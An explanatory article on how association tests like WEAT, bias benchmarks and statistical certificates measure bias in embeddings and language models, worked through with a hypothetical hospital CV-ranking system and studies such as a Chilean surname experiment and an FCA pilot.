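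WEAT scores also predicted the decisions, but less well. The comparison between the two methods is unfair because Bai and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's own vectors and used two separate OpenAI embedding models instead. GPT-4 also did the sorting and made the decision within a single prompt, so its sorting could have influenced its decision. And the decision closely resembled the association test, with the same two people and the same two themes.

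GPT-4 followed the stereotype much more often when asked to divide science and the humanities between a man and a woman than when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. In the yes-or-no format, it approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying the humanities 100% of the time. A recruiter who asks it to compare two finalists could therefore get more biased advice than one who asks about each applicant separately.

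### Chilean surnames

A decision test with more realistic evidence gave a very different result. In Santiago, certain surnames are common among the wealthy and rare elsewhere. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used ten of them, along with ten common surnames and ten rare ones with no link to wealth. The last ten were included to check that the models were responding to status and not just to an unusual name.

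To measure association, Abdullah X had eight language models divide 100 points among possible universities and types of school for a person with a given surname. The association score is how many more points the models gave to high-status options for elite surnames than for common surnames. In another version of the test, the models could decline to guess.

In the decision task, the models scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each application included four kinds of relevant evidence, and only the name changed between versions. Abdullah X decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.10 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and used two one-sided tests to check whether the difference was that small.

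| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Guessed status from an elite surname when free to decline | Decision advantage for elite surnames (standard deviations) | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 100% | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 100% | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | 75% | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | 0% | −0.049 | No |
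| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0% | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | 0% | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 5% | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | 0% | −0.034 | No |

Every model except GPT-5.4 Nano gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and all eight gave them more than rare ones. Gemini had the strongest association, but its decisions showed no advantage for elite surnames. Llama had a weak association and the largest advantage, which was still small. For the two GPT models, the estimates were too imprecise to show that any effect was within the margin.

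Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201, with a p-value of 0.633. With so few models, this is weak evidence either way. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which includes both a strong positive correlation and a fairly strong negative one. Four of the five models that met the equivalence margin had strong associations, which is better evidence against a simple link.

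Abdullah X had also planned to repeat the runs, try the prompts in English and use a different provider for one model. Abdullah X did not run these checks because the study had already cost $7.10, above the $6.75 limit set in advance for starting them. The results therefore apply to one set of prompts and invented applicants.

The results may differ from GPT-4's workshop decisions because the amount of evidence differed. GPT-4 had almost no relevant information about Julia and Ben, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi's recruiters knew only a candidate's gender, while Abdullah X's models had qualifications to compare. A stereotype may have more influence when there is little other information, but none of these studies tested this by varying the amount of evidence.

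### From test questions to bedtime stories

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether short bias tests identify the model that behaves best in ordinary use. One short test used the pronoun sentences from WinoBias, and another checked whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". To represent ordinary use, the researchers had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary customers, and exercises for English learners. They then counted how often the main character was male or female for each of 40 occupations.

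They measured bias in three ways: how far the results were from an equal split, how far they leaned male overall, and how closely they followed occupational stereotypes. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all the short tests. Across the nine combinations of three measures and three kinds of writing, it was the least biased in two, compared with an average of three for a model picked at random each time.

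The results for four Google models were similar. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues report no significant correlation between standard bias measures and measures of longer output. All these models are old, and the researchers used their own prompts rather than a sample of what users type.

The results also differed across the three kinds of writing. A model could write gender-balanced bedtime stories and still invent mostly male customers, so a company that screens CVs would learn little from testing a model on bedtime stories.

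### Where association does predict behaviour

The strongest evidence for association tests comes from models that handle both pictures and text. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied two versions of CLIP and one of BLIP-2 in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. These models represent pictures and sentences as vectors in the same space, so a user can search for pictures with words or for words with a picture.

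In one experiment, the researchers took 1,000 photos of faces from each of six groups, such as Black women and white men. They used a single-item version of WEAT to measure whether each photo was closer to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones, with each word placed in a neutral sentence. Then they had the model retrieve the 500 closest sentences out of about 20,000 and averaged human ratings of how positive the words in them were.

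Photos with more negative associations tended to retrieve more negative words. Across 114 such analyses, the average correlation was 0.83. Forty-two of these were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, but the four experiments on social bias had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.91.

A high correlation is unsurprising because both measures use the same kind of cosine. The association test averages a photo's cosines with 50 sentences, and the search ranks 20,000 sentences by their cosines with the same photo. No training happens between the two steps that could add or remove a bias. Ghate and colleagues respond that a high correlation is not guaranteed, since it was much weaker for some groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.86 for white women.

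The photo experiment compares photos *within* each group. It shows that the test can identify which photos of Black women will retrieve the most negative words. These correlations don't measure how accurately the test predicts the gap between Black women and white men.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between models' association scores and their task performance. This suggests that more capable models often have stronger biases, but task performance does not measure unequal treatment.

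CV search ranks documents directly by cosine similarity, so it is more like picture search than like a chat model giving advice. An association test that used real CVs and job postings might therefore predict the search rankings fairly well. Yadav lists testing actual rankings as future work.

### False alarms and false passes

An association test can flag a model that treats people equally in the task at hand, or pass one that does not. Suppose a Chilean employer had rejected every model in the surname study with an association score above 30. The employer would have rejected Gemini, Claude, Mistral, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen, although four of those five met the equivalence margin. The employer would have kept DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-5.4 Nano, of which only DeepSeek met the margin.

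The false alarms would have led the employer to reject four usable models. But the associations could still be real and harmful. Gemini readily predicted that people with elite surnames had attended prestigious institutions, and that association could shape a story or biography it generated even if it did not affect applicants' scores.

In this research, the clearest cases of biased models passing a test come from direct questions about bias. GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information on 98% of ambiguous questions in a standard benchmark, yet when Bai and colleagues asked it to match people to jobs, it tended to recommend white candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) similarly found that models showed no bias when asked about it explicitly, but mostly paired negative words with *transgender*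 and positive ones with *cisgender* in a word-sorting test. None of these studies includes a current embedding that passed WEAT and then produced unfair hiring decisions, so how often that happens is unknown.

A list written beforehand can miss some harms. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can form new biases through exploration, which a list of familiar stereotypes would not include. A test can also leave out familiar groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's WEAT covered only gender, but in another experiment they added phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" to postings, and the average recommendation fell more for Black candidates (from 8.45 to 6.25) than for white candidates (from 7.16 to 6.16). The two groups' averages ended up almost level, but one of the six models, Mistral, rated non-white candidates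 1.27 points below white ones.

Even a test of real decisions can give a false pass if it compares the wrong groups. In the surname study, Qwen treated elite and common surnames as equivalent. But it gave applicants lower scores when their surnames were shown than when they were not, by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would have missed the larger penalty for rare ones.

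## How is a specification matched to the purpose of an evaluation?

A matched specification takes its words from the groups, language and decisions of the application under evaluation. DebIE leaves the matching to the user, and it is harder than picking a standard list. For example, a British hospital that buys software to rank job applicants has to turn a general worry about unfair treatment into a few dozen words, and then decide how to interpret a score on those words.

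### Construct validity

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They call intelligence the construct and an IQ test an operationalisation, meaning an observable but imperfect stand-in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which differences in scores correspond to differences in the construct. Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to algorithmic fairness in 2021, and *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applied them to bias in language technology. In WEAT 6, gender bias is the construct, and the word lists and the formula are the operationalisation.

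Van der Wal and colleagues point out that validity is a property of how someone interprets a score in a particular context. WEAT 6 may be good evidence that men's names lie closer to career words in a certain embedding, but poor evidence that a hospital's software is fair.

A test has content validity if its items cover every relevant part of the construct and nothing else. WEAT 6 would fall short for the hospital because it contains no clinical jobs. The domestic-work list includes *mom*, which falls outside the construct. Van der Wal and colleagues also suggest that gender bias has several parts, including the assumption that a person is male unless the text says otherwise. WEAT can miss this part even with suitable words, because if nursing and engineering titles share a lean towards *he*, it cancels out in the comparison.

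Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct. The six lists of female words that Antoniak and Mimno compared had poor convergent validity, since they gave very different results for the same book reviews. However, two WEATs may agree only because both depend on cosines, whatever words they contain. Agreement between a WEAT and the software's actual rankings would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between two WEATs.

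Discriminant validity, which van der Wal and colleagues call divergent validity, requires that a score not vary with things it isn't supposed to measure, such as grammatical gender. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) calculated WEAT scores from social media posts for different American metropolitan areas. Areas with more anti-Black scores also had more racial animus on several other measures, even after controlling for social and demographic differences. However, the scores predicted animus only through how often the names appeared in the posts. A score can therefore appear to have excellent convergent validity without measuring what its users think it measures.

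A word list has predictive validity if scores calculated before a system is built predict how the system will treat people. Katô and Miyao's matched lists had predictive validity for coreference resolution but hardly any for hate speech detection.

### How often do researchers check?

Many tests of current language models have had little validation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

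In 12% of the papers, the researchers relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking test items from easily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its authors choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. A developer who runs WEAT 6 because it comes with the software is also using a convenience sample, and nobody chose its words to represent the jobs at a hospital.

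*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for bias often agreed only weakly. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks, so a test's design seems to have affected the rankings more than the group it covered.

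One of the benchmarks, BBQ, includes questions that the text does not answer. For example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. If it answers "John", it may be following a stereotype, or it may just be reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Because the bias benchmarks agree only weakly, a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. This weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, since bias may have many separate parts.

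Vectors trained on too little text can also pass a word-list test, as the Arabic news vectors showed, so a pass may reflect poor vectors rather than fair ones. An easy safeguard is to run the flowers and insects test as well. If the vectors don't even associate flowers with pleasant words, passing a gender test is very weak evidence that they are free of gender stereotypes.

### From a harm to a list of groups

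In an invented example, a hospital's software averages the vectors of all the words in a CV, does the same for the job posting, and ranks the CVs by their cosine similarity to the posting. Recruiters read only the top 20.

"Gender bias" is too vague to test here. The checklist that van der Wal and colleagues offer to designers of bias measures begins with the harm the measure should predict and the task in which it occurs. The hospital could write that a qualified woman who applies for an engineering post might miss the top 20 more often than an equally qualified man. The harm would then fall on qualified women, and the relevant decision would be whether a recruiter reads the CV. The final outcome to measure would be the share of qualified women and of qualified men who reach the top 20. The hospital would need separate statements for men who apply for nursing posts and for any ethnic group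 it is concerned about.

Choosing the groups takes local knowledge. If many of the hospital's applicants trained in India, the Philippines or Nigeria, the test needs names from those countries, which the standard lists lack. Combining them in one list of "foreign names" would be a mistake, because averaging could hide a penalty for Nigerian names. Recruiters and staff associations may know which groups have had trouble in the past. Van der Wal and colleagues recommend involving the people a system could harm, along with social scientists and linguists.

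The other two lists should come from the hospital's own documents. WEAT 6 represents careers with words such as *executive* and *salary*, but the engineering postings may use words such as *ventilation*, *maintenance* and *calibration*. The software compares CVs with the words in the postings, so an association between men and *calibration* could affect the rankings even if the embedding does not associate men with *salary*.

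### Finding words by mutual information

Nobody can read thousands of documents to find their typical words. Katô and Miyao automated part of the search with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows how much more common a word is under one label than in the text as a whole. Their labels marked tweets as hateful or harmless, and also by the group concerned. For a label $l$ and a word $w$, the formula is

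$$\mathrm{PMI}(l,w) = \log_2 \frac{\theta_{l,w}}{\sum_{l'} \mu_{l'}\,\theta_{l',w}}$$

Here $\theta_{l,w}$ is the probability that a word drawn from a tweet with label $l$ is $w$, and $\mu_l$ is the probability that a tweet has that label. The denominator averages the word's frequency over all labels. PMI is 0 if the word is as common under the label as overall, and 1 if it is twice as common.

Take 200 hateful and 800 harmless tweets of ten words each, with invented counts:

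| Word | Uses in hateful tweets (2,000 words) | Uses in harmless tweets (8,000 words) | Frequency in hateful tweets | Frequency overall | PMI with "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *idiot* | 12 | 8 | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 1.58 |
| *tomorrow* | 4 | 16 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| A misspelling | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 2.32 |

*Idiot* scores 1.58, the base-2 logarithm of 3, because it is three times as common in hateful tweets as overall. But the misspelling, which occurs once, scores 2.32, the highest score possible with these labels. Katô and Miyao therefore excluded words that appeared in fewer than ten tweets and, where scores were tied, preferred the more frequent word. Still, if a dozen people copied the same hateful message, an innocent word in it would also score 2.32 and would pass the filter.

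For each list, the calculation produced 40 candidates, and the researchers made the final selection by hand. Many candidates were unsuitable, because PMI finds words that distinguish one set of tweets from another, whatever the reason. The candidates for hateful words included *flourish* and *yall*, those for men included *tomorrow* and *health*, and those for women included *almost* and *movie*.

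Some of the choices had drawbacks either way. Katô and Miyao removed three sexist insults from the hateful words because the insults are associated with women. Keeping them would have linked women to hatefulness by definition, but without them the test omits some words people use to abuse women.

The word lists for race come from the application's own data, but they may still measure approval rather than race. The words for white-sounding tweets include *amazing*, *awesome* and *nice*, while those for African-American-sounding tweets include *goin*, *bruh* and *tryna*. The harmless attribute words include *liked*, *excited* and *perfect*. *Awesome* may be close to *perfect* because both express approval, whatever the writer's dialect.

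The hospital could use PMI to find the words that distinguish engineering postings from nursing postings. It could also label past CVs by the applicant's sex and look for words more common in women's CVs, such as *netball* or *maternity*. These words may affect the ranking more than names do. If all word vectors have length 1 and we ignore differences in the length of their averages, a CV's similarity to a posting is the average similarity of its words to the posting. In a CV of 400 words, replacing one name with another that is 0.10 less similar to the posting lowers the average by 0.10/400, or 0.00025. If 20 other words are each 0.10 less similar, the average falls by 0.005, 20 times as much. A specification containing only names would miss most of that difference.

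### Checking the words

The hospital should also check candidate words for frequency, ambiguity and grammar. Frequency alone can affect a score, so it should avoid rare names and make sure the names on the two target lists are about equally common in the embedding's training text.

Ambiguous words are harder to detect automatically. WEAT 7 and WEAT 8 both include *sister* among their female terms, but in a British hospital, a sister is a senior nurse. The word would lie close to *nurse* and *ward* partly because it is a job title, and the test would count this as an association between nursing and women in general. A frequency count would not reveal the problem, but anyone who works on a ward would spot it. If the hospital also recruited in Spanish, the test would have to include both the masculine and feminine forms of each job title.

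### Short lists or long ones?

A longer word list covers more of the construct, but it is harder to keep free of unsuitable words. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) used short lists in *REDDITBIAS* to test chat models for bias about religion, race, gender and sexual orientation. They represented each group with a few near-synonyms, such as *gays*, *lesbians* and *homosexuals*. They took negative stereotypes from sociological research and then added loose antonyms, such as *generous* for *greedy*.

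Even these lists have flaws. The terms for Muslims include *arabs*, although most Muslims are not Arabs and some Arabs are Christians. The lists for race contrast *african americans* with *americans*, although African Americans belong to both groups.

Barikeri and colleagues then searched Reddit for comments that contained both a group term and a negative stereotype from the matching list. Annotators read 11,873 of these comments and judged 68% of them to be biased, with shares ranging from 52% for comments about Jews to 87% for comments about Black people. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In about a third of the comments, the two terms appeared together without expressing the stereotype, for instance because the writer was describing someone else's prejudice. An embedding algorithm counts all such pairs in the same way, so even with precise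 word lists, a WEAT score reflects both comments that express prejudice and comments that only discuss it.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) aimed for coverage instead. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to generate word lists for gender, age and religion. For each group, they requested 300 words at a time and repeated the request 15 times. After removing duplicates, they had 1,154 words for women and 1,358 for men.

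The word lists were meant to include only correctly spelled words that name a group unambiguously and carry no stereotype. They also excluded personal names and compounds such as *male developer*. One person checked the 324 most frequent pairs of male and female words against these criteria and kept 142. *Manager* was too ambiguous for the list of male words, and *monk* was too ambiguous for the list of words for Buddhists. *European* was associated with Christianity but didn't name Christians. The check left 75 words for Islam but only 18 for Buddhism.

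The final gender list was also incomplete, with only about 56% of the words on an established list that the researchers had checked in the same way. However, the words it added were more frequent in their text than the words it lacked.

Cleaning the target lists matters for a WEAT because irrelevant words make the test worse at detecting an association. Suppose each list has 20 relevant words and a developer adds 20 that have nothing to do with the group. The average difference between the lists falls by about half, but chance variation falls by only about 30% if the new words vary as much as the old ones. Adding 20 relevant words instead would reduce chance variation without shrinking the difference.

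A word list's coverage matters more when the list is used to search for sentences than when it is used to count mentions. Görge and colleagues used their lists to count how often a body of text mentioned each group, and adding words beyond the 30 most frequent hardly changed the resulting measure of gender balance. But they also used the lists to find sentences that might contain stereotypes, and any word missing from a list could cause the search to miss a relevant sentence.

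The hospital could not use these generated lists as they are, because they name groups but contain no attributes. They also exclude personal names, which are often the most obvious sign of gender or ethnicity on a CV. A language model could still propose candidate terms from the postings and CVs for people at the hospital to check. Since only 142 of 324 frequent pairs passed one person's check, the hospital should expect to discard many of the proposed terms.

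### Deciding what counts as a pass

The hospital should exclude some words from any debiasing so that it can test on them afterwards, and it should finalise the word list before looking at scores. A developer who keeps dropping words until the score predicts the software's rankings may end up with a list that works only for those rankings. Van der Wal and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting and recommend checking the list on other data.

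The pass threshold also needs to be fixed in advance, and their checklist includes the question of who decides what counts as a low score. It makes sense to base the main threshold on the gap between groups in the share of people who reach the top 20, because that gap has a clearer meaning for a job applicant than a value of $d$. The hospital might decide with staff representatives that a gap of five percentage points or more would be unacceptable.

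The choice of margin determines how much data the test needs. Suppose 20% of qualified applicants in both groups reach the top 20. By the standard formula for two one-sided tests, the hospital would need about 1,100 qualified applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than five percentage points. With a margin of two points, it would need nearly 6,900 in each group. These figures are rough because applicants for the same post compete for the same 20 places. A small hospital may have to pool several years of applications or accept an inconclusive result.

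Changing only the name on each CV requires fewer applicants, since each CV serves as its own comparison. But this test measures only the effect of names and can't detect a penalty for the words *netball* or *maternity*, so the hospital also needs to compare the real CVs of qualified women and men.

### Describing a text and clearing a product

Communication researchers often train an embedding on newspaper text to find out how the coverage portrays a group. They use the vectors to summarise the text and have no product to approve. The evidence for using association measures for this purpose is fairly good.

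In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice the associations that an embedding measure detects. They used a score that compares a group's closeness to words for admiration with its closeness to words for fear. They removed every sentence about Italians from a collection of nearly 700,000 German news articles, then made three versions of the collection by adding back different sets of sentences.

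The sentences worked in pairs. In one pair from the first set, one sentence mentioned an Italian actor and the other called another actor's performance admirable, so *Italian* was linked to admiration only through the word *actor*. A second set linked Italians to fear in the same indirect way, and a third linked them to neither. The researchers trained GloVe 100 times with each set. The typical score leaned towards admiration with the first set, towards fear with the second, and fell in between with the third.

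Then 1,937 people each read 50 of the added sentences from one version and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. Their ratings largely matched the scores. The version they read accounted for 20% of the variation in how positive they found the portrayal, 21% in perceived admiration and 16% in perceived fear. Contrary to one prediction, readers of the admiration sentences did not perceive less fear than readers of the neutral ones.

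In the experiment, the fear set contained openly frightening sentences about other subjects and the neutral set did not, so readers may have reacted partly to the general tone. Müller and colleagues chose Italians because the newspapers portrayed them in a balanced way, so the method may not work for groups that face strong prejudice. The experiment compared only three levels of association, so it does not show whether a score twice as high conveys an association twice as strong. Müller and colleagues conclude that each new use of the measure needs its own validation.

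A media researcher with a validated word list can reasonably report that a newspaper links Italians with admiration more than with fear, because the test includes the one group, two emotions and one collection of text that the claim covers. The same WEAT could be almost no evidence for the claim the hospital wants to make, that its software does not disadvantage qualified applicants. That claim covers many groups and every word on a CV, and it depends on how the software turns vectors into a ranking.

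### Three tests of a CV-matching service

The table compares what the hospital could learn from a standard list, a matched specification and a test of the software itself.

| | Standard list (WEAT 6) | Matched specification | Application test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Material** | Eight male and eight female American first names, with career and family words | Men's and women's names from the hospital's applicants, with engineering and nursing words from its postings | Past CVs of qualified applicants, and copies with different names |
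| **Measurement** | Whether men's names are closer to career words than women's names are | Whether men's names are closer to engineering words than women's names are | The share of qualified women and men in the top 20, and how far a new name moves a CV |
| **Could show** | A general association between men and careers | A stereotype about the hospital's own jobs in the vectors that the software uses | Unequal chances of reaching a recruiter, whether or not they come from the vectors |
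| **Could not show** | Whether the vectors contain stereotypes about nurses or engineers | The effect of other words on a CV, or the size of any gap in the rankings | Why a gap exists, or how the software treats jobs and groups outside the sample |

Suppose the embedding has a $d$ of 0.10 on WEAT 6 and 0.95 on the matched specification. When the hospital changes the names on engineering applications, the CVs move by only one place on average. But 24% of qualified men reach the top 20, compared with 15% of qualified women.

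The hospital would have found nothing wrong if it had run only WEAT 6. The matched specification reveals a stereotype about engineering, but the name changes suggest that names account for little of the nine-point gap. The next step would be to look for other words that are more common in women's CVs and that make those CVs less similar to the engineering postings. If *part-time* were one of them, the hospital could remove working hours from the text that the software compares, then measure the gap again. Running WEAT 6 again would not show whether the repair had worked, because the faulty version had already passed it.

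## What could a bias certificate truthfully state?

The hospital's supplier may want a bias certificate to show every buyer. The best evidence that one could be useful comes from research on chat models, where a certificate can cover prompts that nobody has tried by estimating a failure rate for a defined population of prompts.

### Certifying a chat model

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, argue that an ordinary benchmark covers only the prompts it contains, some of which may have been in a model's training data. Their system, LLMCert-B, starts with prompts that are identical except for a sensitive attribute, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. It excludes questions where the attribute could reasonably affect the answer, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent.

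The system puts the same randomly generated text in front of both prompts, and an automatic judge decides whether the answers show bias. Repeating this with new random text gives a series of independent trials. The certificate is a confidence interval for the probability

$$C(\Delta, D, L) = \Pr\nolimits_{P\sim\Delta}\,[\,D(L(P_1),\ldots,L(P_s)) = 0\,]$$

Here $L$ is the model, $\Delta$ is the distribution that supplies each set of prompts $P$, and $D$ is the judge, which gives 0 when it finds no bias.

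Suppose the judge finds no bias in 50 trials. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 50 clean trials is $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A perfect result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Chaudhary and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which sets a lower and an upper bound on the rate and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each. This raises the upper bound to 7.1%, so their best certificates put the probability of an unbiased answer between 0.93 and 1.0.

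The one-sided bound falls below 1% after 299 clean trials and below 0.1% after 2,995. A certificate based on 50 trials took only one or two minutes, so a developer could run many more.

This is much stronger evidence than a non-significant WEAT result. It applies to untested prompts from the same distribution, and a small sample widens the interval instead of making the test easier to pass. It also doesn't require access to the model's internal vectors.

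In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into a programming language. A Lumos program sets the number of trials, the confidence level, how prompts are generated and what counts as success. In one example, a model completes a sentence for a male engineer and for a female engineer, with 1,000 trials. The paper reports no new bias results, but if none of the 1,000 trials showed bias, the two-sided method would give an upper bound of about 0.37% on the rate of biased responses.

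The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution. The judge must stay the same throughout the test and start a new session for each trial, so that earlier answers cannot influence its decision.

### The limits of the guarantee

A certificate from LLMCert-B covers one set of prompts combined with one kind of added text. With no added text, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time on 250 sentences about professions. When Chaudhary and colleagues added random mixtures of text meant to bypass its safety training, the certified range for that rate averaged 80% to 96%. For a small Mistral model, the rate fell from 100% to a certified range of 22% to 42%. Newer models have replaced both, but the same sentences could still produce very different certificates for a current model, depending on the added text.

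*Lumos* shows the same problem outside language. The researchers gave a model that handles pictures 200 simulated driving scenes and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. The interval for the probability of a correct answer was 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain. A certificate based on the clear scenes would have been correct, but useless in heavy rain.

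The certificate also depends on how accurately the judge detects bias. For the sentences about professions, Chaudhary and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of 490 pairs of answers. When the judge reported bias, the annotators usually agreed, but the judge missed half of the pairs they considered biased. If it also misses half of the failures in a new test, an upper bound of 5.8% on detected failures corresponds to about 11.6% on failures that people would recognise. The researchers acknowledge that their certificates probably make the models look better than they are.

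Some models avoided biased answers by refusing to respond, and these refusals counted as unbiased. A recruitment tool that refused to assess anyone could get a perfect certificate in the same way.

Most of the certificates compare only men with women or Black people with white people. They also measure only the effect of changing the attribute itself. Like the hospital's name swaps, they would therefore miss a penalty for a word such as *netball*.

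A mathematical proof would not solve that problem either. *FairQuant Certifying and Quantifying Fairness of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a way to certify that a neural network treats any two people the same if they differ only in a protected attribute. Such a proof covers every possible input, but its guarantee would not apply to two CVs if only one contains the word *netball*, because they differ in something other than sex.

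### Why a standard word list is not a sample

WEAT 6 does not support even a limited claim about words outside its lists, because nobody drew its words at random from a larger population. The hospital could make such a claim if it sampled its own words. Suppose it advertises 400 job titles and draws 50 at random. For each title, it measures the difference between the average cosine with men's names and the average cosine with women's names. If none of the 50 differences exceeds a limit set in advance, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5.8% of its job titles, or 23 of the 400, exceed it. This claim covers the untested titles, but only for those names and that set of vectors.

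### Bias tests as software tests

Software companies often run automatic tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and release the new version only if it passes. In *Pipelines for Social Bias Testing of Large Language Models*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy propose doing the same with bias tests. They also suggest badges for public model repositories. One badge would show that the developer had run the tests, another would display the scores, and a third would show that a different team had reproduced them.

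They advise against badges that show only pass or fail, because users might think that a model that passes is free of bias. An automatic release decision does need a threshold, but a developer could use one internally and still publish the score, the threshold and the words on the list.

There is a strong case for testing models often, because a new version can be more biased than the last. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that standard training methods such as reinforcement learning improved the overall quality of responses but widened the gaps in quality between demographic groups. A certificate issued before that training would not have been valid afterwards. Nozza and colleagues also note that people who download a model from a public repository may not notice that its developer has updated it.

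The comparison with software works less well when a WEAT result is the reason to block a release. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 is wrong, but an embedding that fails WEAT contains an association that the finished product may not act on. In the Chilean surname study, for example, four models had strong associations but treated elite and common surnames equivalently. A WEAT failure is therefore a reason to investigate whether the hospital's actual rankings show an unacceptable gap, which would be a reason to block the release.

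Repeated testing can also produce misleading results. An unbiased model that takes 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of failing at least one. If a biased model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer who trains five such models has a 67% chance of getting at least one that passes, and could release that one. A certificate should therefore report how many versions and tests the developer tried.

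Nozza and colleagues discuss keeping the test material secret so that developers cannot train models to pass it. Secrecy would make cheating harder, but buyers could not check whether the test words suit their purpose. An independent tester could publish the list of groups and tasks but keep some test items private.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot study

Researchers at the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, found that running several kinds of test is safer than relying on one. Their paper, *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), examined six sets of embeddings for bias about gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socio-economic background. It is staff research, and the FCA does not present it as guidance for firms.

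Using WEAT, Dwyer and colleagues found no significant association between gender and work or family in any of the six. Caliskan and colleagues had found a strong one in the same word2vec vectors. Dwyer and colleagues suspect the results differ because they represented gender with words such as *he* and *she* instead of first names. They also used different work and family words, so the change from names may not be the only cause.

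Some of the positive results were also hard to interpret. Five of the six embeddings associated socio-economic background with wealth, but the word lists for background included *rich*, *wealthy* and *poor*. We would expect an embedding that captures the meanings of those words to show this association.

The researchers then applied Hard Debiasing and measured bias in four ways:

| Measure | Result after debiasing |
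|---|---|
| WEAT | Most of the significant associations weakened or disappeared |
| Average component along the bias direction | Close to zero in most cases, as the method is designed to achieve |
| Analogies | More biased answers in all six embeddings; in GloVe, 33 out of 95 compared with 17 before |
| Classifier | Recovered the original gender lean of 92% of the GloVe words tested |

Some of the extra biased analogies reflect damage to the vectors. After debiasing, GPT-2 completed every analogy from *man* to *woman* with *uncle*, and the embedding from the software package spaCy completed ten analogies about rich and poor people with *unemployed*. A developer who ran only WEAT would have missed both the damage and the remaining gender information.

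Dwyer and colleagues conclude that no single technique fully captures bias in embeddings and that using several gives a clearer picture. A certificate should report each result separately, because a good result could offset a bad one in an average. Their four measures use only the vectors, and the researchers also recommend studying finished products.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act classes many AI systems used in employment as high-risk. Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against those biases. These duties concern data and how developers manage it. Article 10 sets no maximum gap between the selection rates of women and men and does not prescribe WEAT or any other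 test.

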